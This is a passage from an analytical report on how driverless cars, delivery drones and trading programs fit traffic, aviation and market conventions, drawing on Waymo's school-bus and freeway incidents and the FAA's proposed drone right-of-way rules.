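A vehicle can also be so predictable that pedestrians take advantage of it. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, the planning researcher Millard-Ball (2016) imagines city centres in 2050 that are gridlocked even though self-driving cars are the norm. According to UC Santa Cruz, pedestrians in his model give way to human-driven cars but step out in front of self-driving ones, knowing that these cars will obey the law and have no driver who might be drunk or distracted.

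The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the reasoning. Going first is worth 1 to either party, and waiting is worth 0. A collision is worth -100 to the pedestrian and -50 to the vehicle's side. The pedestrian's payoff is listed first.

| | Vehicle yields | Vehicle drives on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Pedestrian steps out** | 1, 0 | −100, −50 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Let *q* be the chance that the vehicle fails to yield to a pedestrian who steps out. Stepping out is worth (1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 1 − 101*q*, and waiting is worth 0. The pedestrian should step out if *q* is below about 1%. If one driver in 20 would fail to stop, stepping out is worth −4.05. If the automated vehicle fails once in 10,000 times, stepping out is worth 0.99.

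Neither vehicle benefits from a collision, so only the pedestrian's estimate of *q* matters. A published safety record lowers that estimate, so the evidence the maker gathers for approval could also encourage people to walk in front of its truck.

Whether this is a problem depends on who has priority. At a marked crossing, the pedestrian may be using a right that drivers often ignore. Millard-Ball's abstract, which *Dear Reader* quotes, suggests that automated vehicles may help create neighbourhoods designed around pedestrians. But where the truck has priority, it still has to brake for people who ignore the rule, and enough of them could keep it from making its deliveries. UC Santa Cruz reports Millard-Ball's view that this disadvantage may slow the adoption of self-driving cars.

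Survey responses fit the model. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists an Australian survey in which 493 people were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones. They also thought doing so was less risky and reported more trust. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those with more trust in automated vehicles were more willing to cross in front of them.

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested what people do when the vehicle might not yield. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings in front of a small automated vehicle. Whenever the two were on course to meet, the vehicle's software chose full or half speed at random, with probabilities from a game-theoretic model. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested moments. This percentage is a weak measure of their boldness, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting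 point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

The emergency stops are more informative. A safety operator made three, and the pedestrians involved all said that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive. They behaved aggressively because they were sure that someone would stop the vehicle, as Millard-Ball's model predicts. The setting was artificial, though, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s and pedestrians had to take small steps from tile to tile.

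Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle could discourage people from pushing in by coming uncomfortably close, without a real risk of collision. This might be tolerable at walking pace or below. A truck that did it on a public road would struggle to meet a careful-driver benchmark, and its maker would have to defend a policy of intimidating people on foot.

Evidence from real streets so far does not match the surveys. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) describes research in which people expected fully automated cars always to stop for them, but observation found no discernible difference in how they behaved around automated and human-driven cars. The pedestrians Pu and colleagues studied were, if anything, more careful around automated cars. One explanation is that questionnaires describe an ideal vehicle, whereas pedestrians don't know how well a real one works.

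The difference may shrink with experience. Someone who encounters a single test car can't learn how it behaves, but people who live on the truck's routes will see it every day. The truck's maker should therefore count how often pedestrians step out when the truck has priority, and check whether the number rises over the first year.

### Whether people want every rule kept

For *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?*, Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst (2021) held focus groups and online discussions around Bristol, England. Participants wanted to know how automated vehicles would handle everyday situations, such as overtaking a cyclist, edging out of a busy junction, or meeting a pedestrian who wants to cross where there are no lights, whereas developers and regulators tend to discuss rare exceptions to the rules. Many of the British rules for these everyday situations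 use "should" rather than "must", so a promise to obey the law would not have answered their questions.

Ricci and colleagues also describe a public consultation in which the British law commissions asked whether automated vehicles should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through a group of pedestrians. The responses were very mixed. People who answer a consultation are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that a maker can't assume the public supports either strict obedience or sensible exceptions.

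Fraade-Blanar and colleagues distinguish people's expectations about what drivers *will* do from their expectations about what drivers *ought* to do. This distinction may explain some of the disagreement. A rolling stop can meet the first kind of expectation and fail the second. Crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down van probably meets both, while crossing it to pass a queue at a red light fails both. These violations are therefore likely to affect trust differently, even though a rule checker counts each as a breach.

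People also have reason to judge a machine's violation more harshly than a person's. Suppose, in an invented case, that an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that the trucks' software has a serious fault. A faulty truck would run one red light in 10, and a sound one would run one in 10,000. After seeing one truck run a red light, the observer should put the chance of a fault at about 91%:

0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.91.

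Every truck with the same software shares the fault, so the observer should now distrust the whole fleet. A human driver who runs a red light gives much less reason to distrust other drivers.

The maker could measure the effect by showing one group a clip of the truck crossing a solid line to pass the van, and another group a clip of it waiting. Both groups would rate their trust before the clip, after it, and again after hearing why the truck acted as it did. If the explanation restores most of the lost trust, the maker has a good reason to publish the truck's permitted departures in advance. The maker should also watch a crossing near the scene of any real violation for several weeks, because people who say they no longer trust the truck may still step out in front of it.

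## Learn from violations after approval

The delivery truck will eventually break a traffic rule on a public road, however well it did in testing. Its maker then has to work out whether the truck or the rule is at fault. Waymo's violations since September 2025 are useful for learning how to do this, because official documents describe many of them in detail.

### Three questions about an incident

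An investigator can ask these questions in order:

1. Did the machine break a clear rule that it had the means to keep?
2. If not, did the rule rely on a human ability that the machine lacked, such as understanding a shouted instruction?
3. Does the rule fail people too, because careful drivers can't tell what it requires or come to harm by obeying it?

If the answer to the first question is yes, the machine has a defect and the maker should repair it. Only the other two questions can reveal a gap in the convention. If the machine lacks a human ability, the maker can try to supply it, or the authorities can provide the same information in machine-readable form. If the rule fails people too, it needs to change for everyone.

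It can be hard to tell a defect from a missing ability, since a car that doesn't notice a red light also lacks an ability. But a red light, unlike a police officer's improvised gesture, is a standard signal that cameras can read, and a maker that puts a car on the road has committed to having the car read it.

The answer to the third question depends on how things turn out for drivers who try to keep the rule, not on how many people break it. The most useful evidence is therefore often what human drivers did at the same place. Suppose three driverless cars entered a closed lane. If all 200 human drivers who came to it went round it correctly, the cones were probably clear enough. If 20 of them entered it too, the cones may be unclear and should be checked.

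Makers have a motive to describe a defect as a gap in the rule, because that moves the blame to whoever wrote it. The investigator should therefore get the vehicle's logs before accepting either explanation.

### School buses

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* notes that passing a stopped school bus with its stop arm out is illegal in every American state. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came up to such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove round its front, near children who were getting off, and along the bus's left side past the stop arm. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the investigation, PE25-013, that the agency opened on 17 October. The agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, given how many miles the cars were driving.

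NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted on 10 December, gives the cause. Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, which include school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle, and started moving again to clear the road.

The software broke a clear rule. It had two legitimate requirements, to stay stopped and to keep out of the way, and it reversed the order the law gives them. An examiner might have caught this by reading the maker's ranking of rules, but a test of earlier software would probably have missed it. The features had been present before, but the problem appeared only after a release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The truck's maker should therefore repeat its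 rule tests after any change to prediction, even if the rules haven't changed.

An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out.

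The car had already stopped for the flashing lights and stop arm, which are standard signals, when it asked a human for help, so the case doesn't show that it lacked a human ability. The company's system, including the assistant, broke a clear rule. Senator Markey, who investigated remote assistance at several companies, told NHTSA that their standards and qualifications for this work vary widely. An authority that certifies a vehicle with remote help should also examine that help, perhaps by sending assistants recorded scenes and counting their wrong answers.

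Five human drivers passed the same bus, three of them travelling in its direction, and Austin's school district has issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses. The rule still doesn't fail people in the relevant sense, since nothing prevented those drivers from waiting. But their violations make it harder to tell whether Waymo's cars were worse than average. The cars had received 24 citations by mid-January, which is about 0.34% of the district's total if both counts cover the same period. Their violation rate was below average only if they made up more than 0.34% of the traffic meeting stopped buses, and nobody has published that share.

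### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 the head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless vehicles about what he called a clear pattern of interference with police and other emergency crews. The letter (NHTSA, 2026) describes vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison asked developers to put their resources into fixing the problem immediately and announced meetings by the end of the month. He mentioned NHTSA's enforcement powers but set no performance standard for the fixes.

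The letter names no company, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) took it to be aimed at Waymo. Local media had reported in late May that a Waymo partly blocked fire trucks on their way to a burning apartment building in Dallas, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

These incidents can't all be interpreted the same way. Cones and flashing lights are standard signals, so a car that ignores them breaks a clear rule. Smoke and fire are not signals, and few traffic codes tell drivers what to do about a burning building because any driver can see that they should avoid it. Giving way to an ambulance in a narrow street also relies on abilities that the written rule doesn't mention, such as understanding both the words and the urgency when a paramedic shouts to back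 up onto the kerb.

Police in Austin had to move a driverless car themselves in March 2026, when it blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that an officer got into the car within a minute and a half of arriving and drove it into a parking garage. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a transport advocacy group, pointed out that officers had no way to do this four years earlier. Being able to move the car is an improvement, but doing so takes an officer away from a shooting to do what a human driver would have done when asked.

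Morrison called the failures a "functional insufficiency" and said that emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. He is right that a gap in the convention doesn't excuse the maker. Makers have known for years that their cars must deal with people directing traffic, and in an earlier inquiry, PE24-016, NHTSA had asked Waymo about failures to follow instructions from police, emergency crews and crossing guards. But the gap does affect the remedy. Better software might recognise smoke, but a fire crew could also use a direct channel to tell the vehicle to leave a street.

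In late July, Congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum federal safety standards for these encounters, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*. Regulators could measure parts of the task objectively, for example by timing how long a vehicle takes to clear a lane after a siren comes within range.

### Floodwater

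In April 2026 a Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio. Waymo recalled about 3,500 vehicles over the incident, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles in* (2026).

If the city has put a barrier across a flooded road, a car that drives round it breaks a clear rule. Without a barrier, the driver has only a general duty of care and has to judge how deep the water is. People are bad at this because muddy water hides the road surface, and drivers drown every year despite public campaigns telling them to turn round. Of the cases here, the unmarked flooded road comes closest to one where the convention doesn't work well for people either, so a careful driver's behaviour would be a poor standard for the machine.

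The maker could refuse to enter any water of unknown depth. This would be safe, but the truck would stop at large puddles. A machine may have a better option that people lack. Suppose the truck's map records the height of the road surface to within a few centimetres. If the water's edge is 40 cm higher than the lowest part of the dip, still water there is 40 cm deep, and the truck can turn back without judging the depth by eye. The map would be wrong if the flood had washed away part of the road, so the truck would still need a cautious limit. Surveying the dips on six fixed routes would not take long.

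### Closed freeway lanes

The construction closure behind California's freeway ban was not the first that Waymo's cars had entered. Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, sets out the sequence:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| April | Waymo's cars drive past ramp-closure signs into construction areas in Phoenix, in six incidents |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area; Waymo pauses freeway driving that month |
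| 17 June | Waymo files a recall of 3,871 driving systems |
| Late July | Freeway rides resume with updated software |
| 5 November | Three cars enter a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame |
| 11 November | The order takes effect |

The cars in May drove between the cones that marked the closed lanes. According to the recall filing, their software either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding some other hazard on the freeway. Failing to recognise a row of cones breaks a clear rule. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because the software again put a reasonable requirement above one that should have come first. But this case is harder to judge, because a driver who swerves into a closed lane to avoid a crash may be doing the right thing. An investigator would need to know what the hazard was and whether the car could have avoided it by braking.

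The traffic break on Highway 280 the next day belongs under the second question, because human drivers can guess what the officer wants.

Waymo says that the construction-zone encounters on Highway 101 caused no injuries or collisions. That is a weak defence, since the DMV was concerned about the workers and equipment inside the closures, and a few lucky outcomes are little evidence of how much risk they faced. The DMV concluded that the problem had continued after Waymo's corrections.

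The order has no end date and applies until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action. It was still in force when Potter reported on it on 18 November. Waymo filed two recalls with the federal regulator on 20 November, but these do not lift a state restriction. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars after California* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company, which had offered freeway driving in five of its operating areas, also stopped it elsewhere. Its service on ordinary streets continues.

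### Penalties made for drivers

The penalties for human drivers who break traffic rules don't transfer easily to a fleet of autonomous vehicles. A human driver risks fines, points on a licence and eventually losing the licence. Morrison's letter notes that drivers who obstruct emergency crews can even go to jail.

Austin's fine for passing a school bus is $300, according to an opinion piece in School Transportation News. Twenty-four fines total $7,200, or less than 1.5 cents for each ride Waymo provides in a week. The district's police say that about 98% of drivers who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second, which they contrast with Waymo's repeated violations. That percentage is weaker evidence of deterrence than it sounds, because most drivers seldom meet a stopped school bus and would probably not get a second citation anyway. Better evidence is that violations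 fell from 10,000–12,000 a year to a little over 7,000 after the district installed cameras, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

Licence points fail for a different reason. If each car had its own licence, a fault spread across 3,000 cars might never put enough points on any one of them. A single licence for the whole fleet would be lost however well the cars drove, because even if each car got only one ticket in ten years, the fleet would collect 300 a year. A fair threshold has to be a rate, such as violations per million miles or per encounter with a stopped bus.

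California has created a substitute for the traffic ticket. Under Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, police have been able since July 2026 to issue a *notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance* when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself. The notice goes to the manufacturer, which must report it to the DMV. The notice itself carries no fine, but it is useful because the DMV can restrict the company's permit. The number of notices will depend partly on where police are, so the DMV should not treat a low count as proof of good driving.

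China is considering a broader rule. *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (崔, 2026), a Xinhua news report, describes a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law that went to the country's top legislature for its first reading in August. The draft would make the manufacturer or importer responsible for handling any traffic violation a vehicle commits while its autonomous-driving function is on. The ordinary rules for drivers would apply when the function is off or the vehicle has only driver assistance.

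This puts the duty on the party most likely to be able to change the software, which is sensible when the software is at fault. It works less well when a manufacturer sells trucks to a delivery company. If the delivery company lets mud build up on a sensor and a truck misses a stop sign, the manufacturer would have to deal with a violation it could not have prevented. A contract could shift the cost back to the delivery company, but it would not make the company clean its sensors as reliably as a direct penalty might. An importer may also be unable to change the software it answers for.

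Restricting a permit suits a fleet better than any of these. California's order takes every Waymo off freeways, where the fault occurs, and leaves the rest of the service alone. It also costs the company far more than a fine would, because cars that avoid freeways take longer routes and their passengers pay more. But it also reduces safety, because the trips move to streets with pedestrians and cyclists.

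But the people who see the violations may not have the power to impose such a restriction. On 20 November, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*, 2025). Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo declined to suspend service. Texas bars its cities from regulating driverless vehicles, so the district could only send more citations and consider going to court. The state can now restrict or revoke an operator's authorisation, and members of the public can complain to the state.

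### Whether one update corrects every vehicle

Waymo can answer that a fleet doesn't need penalties designed to reform drivers one at a time, because correcting its software improves every car, while a person who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. The first part of the school-bus record supports this argument. Waymo traced the first known case of the fault to 22 September 2025 and had updated all 3,067 affected systems by 17 November, eight weeks later, which is faster than any city could retrain thousands of drivers.

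Updates can spread a fault as quickly as they can fix one. This fault arrived in an update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September, about a week before the first known case. A maker can limit the damage by releasing software to a few vehicles first, provided that those vehicles encounter the relevant situation before the others get the update.

The correction did not end the violations. The district's letter of 20 November reported 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo told the district that updates were in place, though the rollout was still under way for some of that time. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports a further violation on 1 December, FOX 7 Austin lists others on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and the NTSB adds one on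 14 January.

| Period | Violations in Austin | Weeks | Violations per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of school year to 20 November | 19 | about 13 | 1.5 |
| 21 November to 14 January | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| The same period without holidays | 6 | about 5 | 1.2 |

The rate appears to have halved only if we ignore school closures for Thanksgiving and the winter holidays. If we exclude about three weeks for these, the old rate would have produced 7.5 violations on average, and six or fewer about 38% of the time by chance. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that the update reduced violations. The update may still have removed the fault it targeted, since at least the violation on 12 January had another cause. The recall report attributes only 12 citations to the fault, which also suggests that the cars had more than one problem with school buses.

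In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours of tests. The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query* covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update therefore didn't fully solve the problem, but the rate of violations may still have fallen. For example, if a fleet had 30 violations in the three months before a fix and 40 in the nine months after it, most would have happened after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by more than half. Outsiders can't do this calculation for Waymo because NHTSA has kept the total confidential.

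Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). If that record is complete, it is much better evidence than anything from the previous winter. It covers roughly 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays, and at the old rate of 1.5 a week, Austin alone would have produced about 30 citations in that time. By the same 3/*n* rule that applies to clean test records, zero citations in 20 weeks implies a rate below about 0.15 a week, a tenth of the old one. But citations depend on cameras and on police reviewing the video, and Waymo has not explained which change made the difference.

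Software probably did correct the fleet's behaviour, but only after several months and more than one attempt. Similarly, after a June recall over construction closures, the fleet returned to the freeways in July but entered a closure again in November. An authority should therefore require the maker to prove that a completed update has fixed the problem.

Suppose the delivery truck has been wrongly passing one stopped school bus in 50, and its maker wants to show that an update has cut the rate below one in 500. The maker needs about 1,500 encounters without a violation. If the truck meets five stopped buses a day, that will take 300 school days, or well over a year, unless tests with real buses on a closed site supply some of the encounters sooner. Until it has that evidence, the maker can keep the truck off school bus routes while the buses are running, as Austin's schools asked Waymo to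 do.

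## Decide whether to change the convention

Some rules require an ability that a machine lacks and that software updates can't supply. The authority can then keep the machine out, wait for better sensors, or change the rule. The FAA proposed changing the rule for drones on 7 August 2025. Its draft regulations, called Part 108, would let drones fly routinely beyond their operators' sight and make some pilots give way to them.

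### What the FAA proposed

At present, small drones must yield to all other aircraft. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), a later notice that summarises the proposal, explains that a drone flying under Part 108 would have right of way over a crewed aircraft unless the crewed aircraft is:

- broadcasting its position;
- taking off or landing at an airport or heliport;
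- in Class B or C airspace, which surrounds the busier airports;
- over a Category 5 area, the most densely populated of five categories.

Broadcasting an aircraft's position is called *electronic conspicuity*. The usual equipment, ADS-B Out, transmits the aircraft's GPS position, altitude and speed at least once a second. The FAA would also accept a cheap portable beacon, but hasn't yet defined the requirements for it.

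The drones would fly no higher than 400 feet, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, and could weigh up to 1,320 pounds, as much as a small two-seat aeroplane.

In "shielded areas", drones would have priority even over aircraft that broadcast, according to *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025), a summary by NAAA, the association of crop-dusting pilots. These areas include the space within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines.

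The proposal encourages crewed aircraft to transmit information that a drone can read, and it takes priority away from those that don't. An authority could make the first change without the second, and the second causes most of the dispute.

### A crop duster meets a delivery drone

Suppose a crop duster is flying at 300 feet over farmland without broadcasting its position, and a small delivery drone approaches at the same height. The pilot isn't breaking any rule, because aircraft that stay low and outside certain airspace don't have to carry ADS-B Out, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress.

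Under the present rules the drone must yield. Its operator also needs a waiver to fly it out of sight, and has to show the FAA how it will detect and avoid other aircraft. Under the proposal none of the exceptions applies, so the pilot must see the drone and give way. Small changes in the situation would alter the answer:

| Situation of the crop duster | Who yields now | Who would yield under the proposal |
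| --- | --- | --- |
| Over the field, not broadcasting | Drone | Crop duster |
| Over the field, broadcasting | Drone | Drone |
| Landing at an airport, not broadcasting | Drone | Drone |
| Landing on a farm strip, not broadcasting | Drone | Unclear |
| Broadcasting, but the drone is within 50 feet of a power line | Drone | Crop duster |

The farm strip is unclear because, as AOPA (2025) complained in its comments to the FAA, the proposal doesn't specify which landing sites count.

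The pilot would probably fail to give way. Pilots often don't see small drones at all. At 120 knots, a pilot who spotted a hovering drone from 650 feet, the average distance in the Oklahoma State experiment, would reach it in just over 3 seconds. To have 10 seconds to react, the pilot would need to spot it from about 2,000 feet.

The drone might not notice the crop duster either. The FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond the operator's sight by December 2025, and GAO found that most relied on receiving ADS-B signals. A drone with no other means of detection would miss this crop duster. The old rule therefore gives the drone a duty it may be unable to perform, and the new one would shift that duty to a pilot who probably can't perform it either. The change would leave the risk of a collision much the same but put the pilot at fault.

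A working beacon would help if the drone can receive its signal. AOPA points out that the proposal doesn't explicitly require a receiver on board the drone. An operator could rely on signals relayed from ground stations instead, but the portable beacons, as proposed, would transmit only from aircraft to aircraft. A pilot who buys a beacon could therefore regain priority and still not be detected by the drone.

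### The agency's reasons

The FAA wants to allow large-scale drone deliveries, surveys and agricultural flights without granting each operator a waiver. AOPA's *Proposed drone rule seeks right-of-way changes* reports that the agency considered requiring all crewed aircraft below 500 feet to carry ADS-B Out, but rejected this because of the cost and burden. Tying right of way to broadcasting is milder, since a pilot can decline to buy the equipment and give way to drones instead.

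The agency also treated a collision with a non-broadcasting aircraft as more likely in Class B and C airspace, where low-flying aircraft are most concentrated around airports. It therefore proposed that only drones flying there or over the densest areas would need to be able to detect such aircraft. Aviation Week's *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece supporting an earlier version of the idea, argued that it would not affect most crewed aircraft, because existing rules keep them above 500 feet except near airports.

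That argument is sound for airlines, but the pilots who would lose priority are those who work below 500 feet. The FAA has acknowledged part of the problem. A 2022 advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without the equipment should yield to drones, and the FAA told GAO that the recommendation overlooked the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, and of police and defence aircraft with permission to switch it off. The same objection applies to the FAA's own proposal in cases that its exceptions don't cover.

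### What the pilots want instead

AOPA objects that the right-of-way rules have depended for decades on how easily an aircraft can manoeuvre. Many drones can stop in mid-air or change direction abruptly, so by that principle they should yield. AOPA also cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which estimated that pilots near airports would detect a small hobbyist drone well under 10% of the time.

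Pilots can't rely on a cockpit display to show them drones they fail to see. The FAA generally bars small drones from transmitting ADS-B because so many of them could overload the frequencies. According to General Aviation News (2025), the proposed Part 108 would still keep drones from transmitting it, and the planned drone traffic-management service would separate drones only from each other. Pilots would have to yield to drones that are hard to see and don't appear on their displays. Part 108 would at least require drones to keep anti-collision lights on, which NAAA had sought for 12 years.

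AOPA's counter-proposal, which a coalition of other pilots' groups largely supports, has these main parts:

- crewed aircraft keep priority in all airspace, with narrow exceptions such as a clearly visible drone hovering to inspect something;
- drones flying out of sight must be able to detect and avoid every crewed aircraft, including those that don't broadcast;
- the FAA approves portable beacons quickly, considers subsidising them, and treats them as one layer of protection among several;
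- drones carry their own ADS-B receivers.

AOPA says the coalition includes groups representing firefighting, agricultural and medical pilots, balloonists and parachutists. NBAA, which represents business aviation, favours having every aircraft share its position. It argues that the right-of-way rules could then stay as they are, because drones would avoid everyone.

The pilots' case is strongest on who should yield. It is weaker on cost, because AOPA asks drone makers to install heavier and more expensive equipment without estimating how many flights that would rule out.

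### Where the proposal stands

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed right of way. The FAA reopened the question from 28 January to 11 February 2026. According to its notice, commenters complained that the rules would change confusingly from place to place, and that the proposed sensors for detecting aircraft that do not broadcast were too expensive and of unproven value. Many supported wider broadcasting, and some wanted the FAA to make it compulsory at low altitude.

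In the notice, the FAA asks seven questions, all about how crewed aircraft could make themselves detectable. They include how soon beacons could reach the market, whether beacons could keep a pilot anonymous, and whether they should warn the pilot when they stop working. The FAA does not ask whether a pilot without a beacon should lose priority, so it seems more interested in making the link between broadcasting and priority workable than in dropping it.

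Every method of detecting aircraft that don't broadcast has weaknesses: cameras confuse aircraft with birds, acoustic sensors pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar limits the drone to one area. ADS-B has weaknesses too. Hills can block its signal at low altitude, and it depends on GPS, which an attacker can jam or falsify. Transportation Department officials told GAO, which published its findings on 4 February, that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to detect and avoid other aircraft.

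The beacons were also less ready than the proposal required. The FAA had a standard for one type, but no manufacturer had built a beacon of that type, partly because of development costs. In tests of portable prototypes, the signal weakened depending on where in the cockpit the device sat, which way it pointed and how the aircraft was built, and these losses could multiply. GAO recommended that the FAA set out roles, costs and technical milestones for getting drones and other aircraft to communicate, and the department agreed.

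The law gives the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the rule had been under White House review since 10 July. Its final wording on priority is therefore unknown. The FAA published the proposal nearly 11 months late, so the final rule may also be late. A drone that can detect aircraft without beacons would suit the present rule, the proposal or the pilots' alternative, so a maker who can afford the sensors does not need to wait for the final rule.

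### Change who may count as the driver

The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and it defines a driver as a person. To accommodate driverless cars, countries added Article 34bis rather than rewrite the treaty's rules of the road. Under the article, in force since July 2022, an automated system satisfies the driver requirement if it complies with the rules on vehicle design and operation. The article applies only in the territory where the national rules on operation are in force, so one country's approval does not oblige its neighbours to admit the vehicle.

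The article changes who may perform the driver's duties but not the duties themselves. A driverless delivery truck must still keep a sufficient distance and give way at junctions, and a cyclist beside it has no new rule to learn. Part 108, by contrast, gives crop duster pilots a new duty because of other people's drones.

Leaving the rules of conduct unchanged has a drawback, because some of them assume a person at the wheel. One is the duty to notify the police and stay at the scene after a crash that injures someone. A driverless truck can stop and send a message, but national law has to specify who answers the officer's questions. Article 34bis permits the maker to attempt the whole of a driver's job, but the maker still has to show that the truck can do it.

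### Criteria for changing a rule

The authority should first establish whether the machine can perform the old duty. If it can, convenience alone is a poor reason to change the rule. The simulations of Amazon's delivery drone suggest that drones can do much of what the present rule requires, though they don't prove that every drone could yield reliably. The authority should also check whether whoever takes over the duty can perform it, since a pilot who seldom spots small drones would be a bad choice.

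Cost is harder to judge, because the cheapest solution may make the wrong people pay. GAO cites a forecast of 1.18 million commercial drones by 2029, and AOPA counts just over 200,000 registered general-aviation aircraft. If a beacon cost as much as a drone's sensor, equipping all the aircraft would cost about a sixth as much as equipping all the drones. The comparison is crude, since many of the aircraft already broadcast and many drones will never leave their operators' sight. Even so, beacons could well be cheaper. Drone companies and their customers would receive most of the benefit, however, so a charge on drone operators could pay for the beacons. The government subsidy AOPA suggests would spread the cost among taxpayers instead.

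The people affected must also be able to learn the new rule and apply it in the moment, but the proposal makes priority depend on facts that pilots can't easily observe. A pilot may not know the population category of the area below, or that a beacon has just failed. Only drones flying under Part 108 would have the new priority, and a pilot can't tell by looking whether a drone is one of them.

Even the draft seems inconsistent. The section for pilots keeps a crewed aircraft's priority in Class B and C airspace, but AOPA found that the section on when drones must yield doesn't mention those areas. An engineer who turned only the drone section into a formula would pass a drone that failed to yield in that airspace.

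Finally, the authority needs a plan for the period when some people follow the new arrangement and others can't. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single morning in 1967, because a gradual change would have killed people. Beacons can only spread gradually, so the plan has to cover encounters with aircraft that lack them.

As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 encounters would end in a collision if nobody reacted. Suppose also that 80% of the crewed aircraft have a working beacon, that drones always avoid those aircraft, and that pilots without beacons see and avoid a drone 10% of the time. If the drones have no other sensors, 200 × 0.9 = 180 encounters still end in a collision. If they can also detect and avoid 70% of the aircraft without beacons, the number falls to 54. Beacons alone would achieve the same result only if the share of aircraft carrying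 them rose to 94%. Giving drones legal priority would not change these numbers unless it persuaded more pilots to buy beacons.

The FAA could therefore approve the beacons first, require drones to receive their signals, and measure what share of low-flying aircraft carry a working one. Until that share was high, drones would keep the duty to yield and would need some other way of detecting aircraft without a working beacon. This would delay some deliveries, but it would avoid penalising pilots for lacking a device they cannot yet buy.

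The truck's maker could apply the same criteria before asking a city to give traffic officers a transmitter that signals driverless vehicles to stop or go. The maker should pay for the devices, and only the officers would need training. But some officers would arrive without a transmitter, and a passer-by might be directing traffic after a crash. The transmitter could make the truck's task easier, but the truck would still have to respond to hand signals.

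## Trading algorithms and the conventions of financial markets

Stock exchanges had to decide whether to change a convention for machines well before aviation regulators did. Programs have traded for decades under rules written for people. After a crash in May 2010, American regulators took about six months to rewrite one of those rules.

### The rules a trading program inherits

An exchange lists the offers to buy and sell each share in an *order book*. It ranks offers to buy, called bids, by price, with the highest first, and ranks bids at the same price by when they arrived. The bids for an invented share might be:

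| Place in the queue | Bid | Shares wanted | Time placed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $40.00 | 300 | 10:00:01 |
| 2 | $40.00 | 200 | 10:00:04 |
| 3 | $39.98 | 300 | 9:59:50 |
| 4 | $0.01 | 1,000 | 9:30:00 |

If the top-ranked bidder wants only 300 shares, someone selling 400 "at the market", meaning at the best prices available, sells 300 to that bidder and 100 to the next. The exchange's computer applies this ranking, so a trading program can't break it and an examiner doesn't need to check whether the program follows it.

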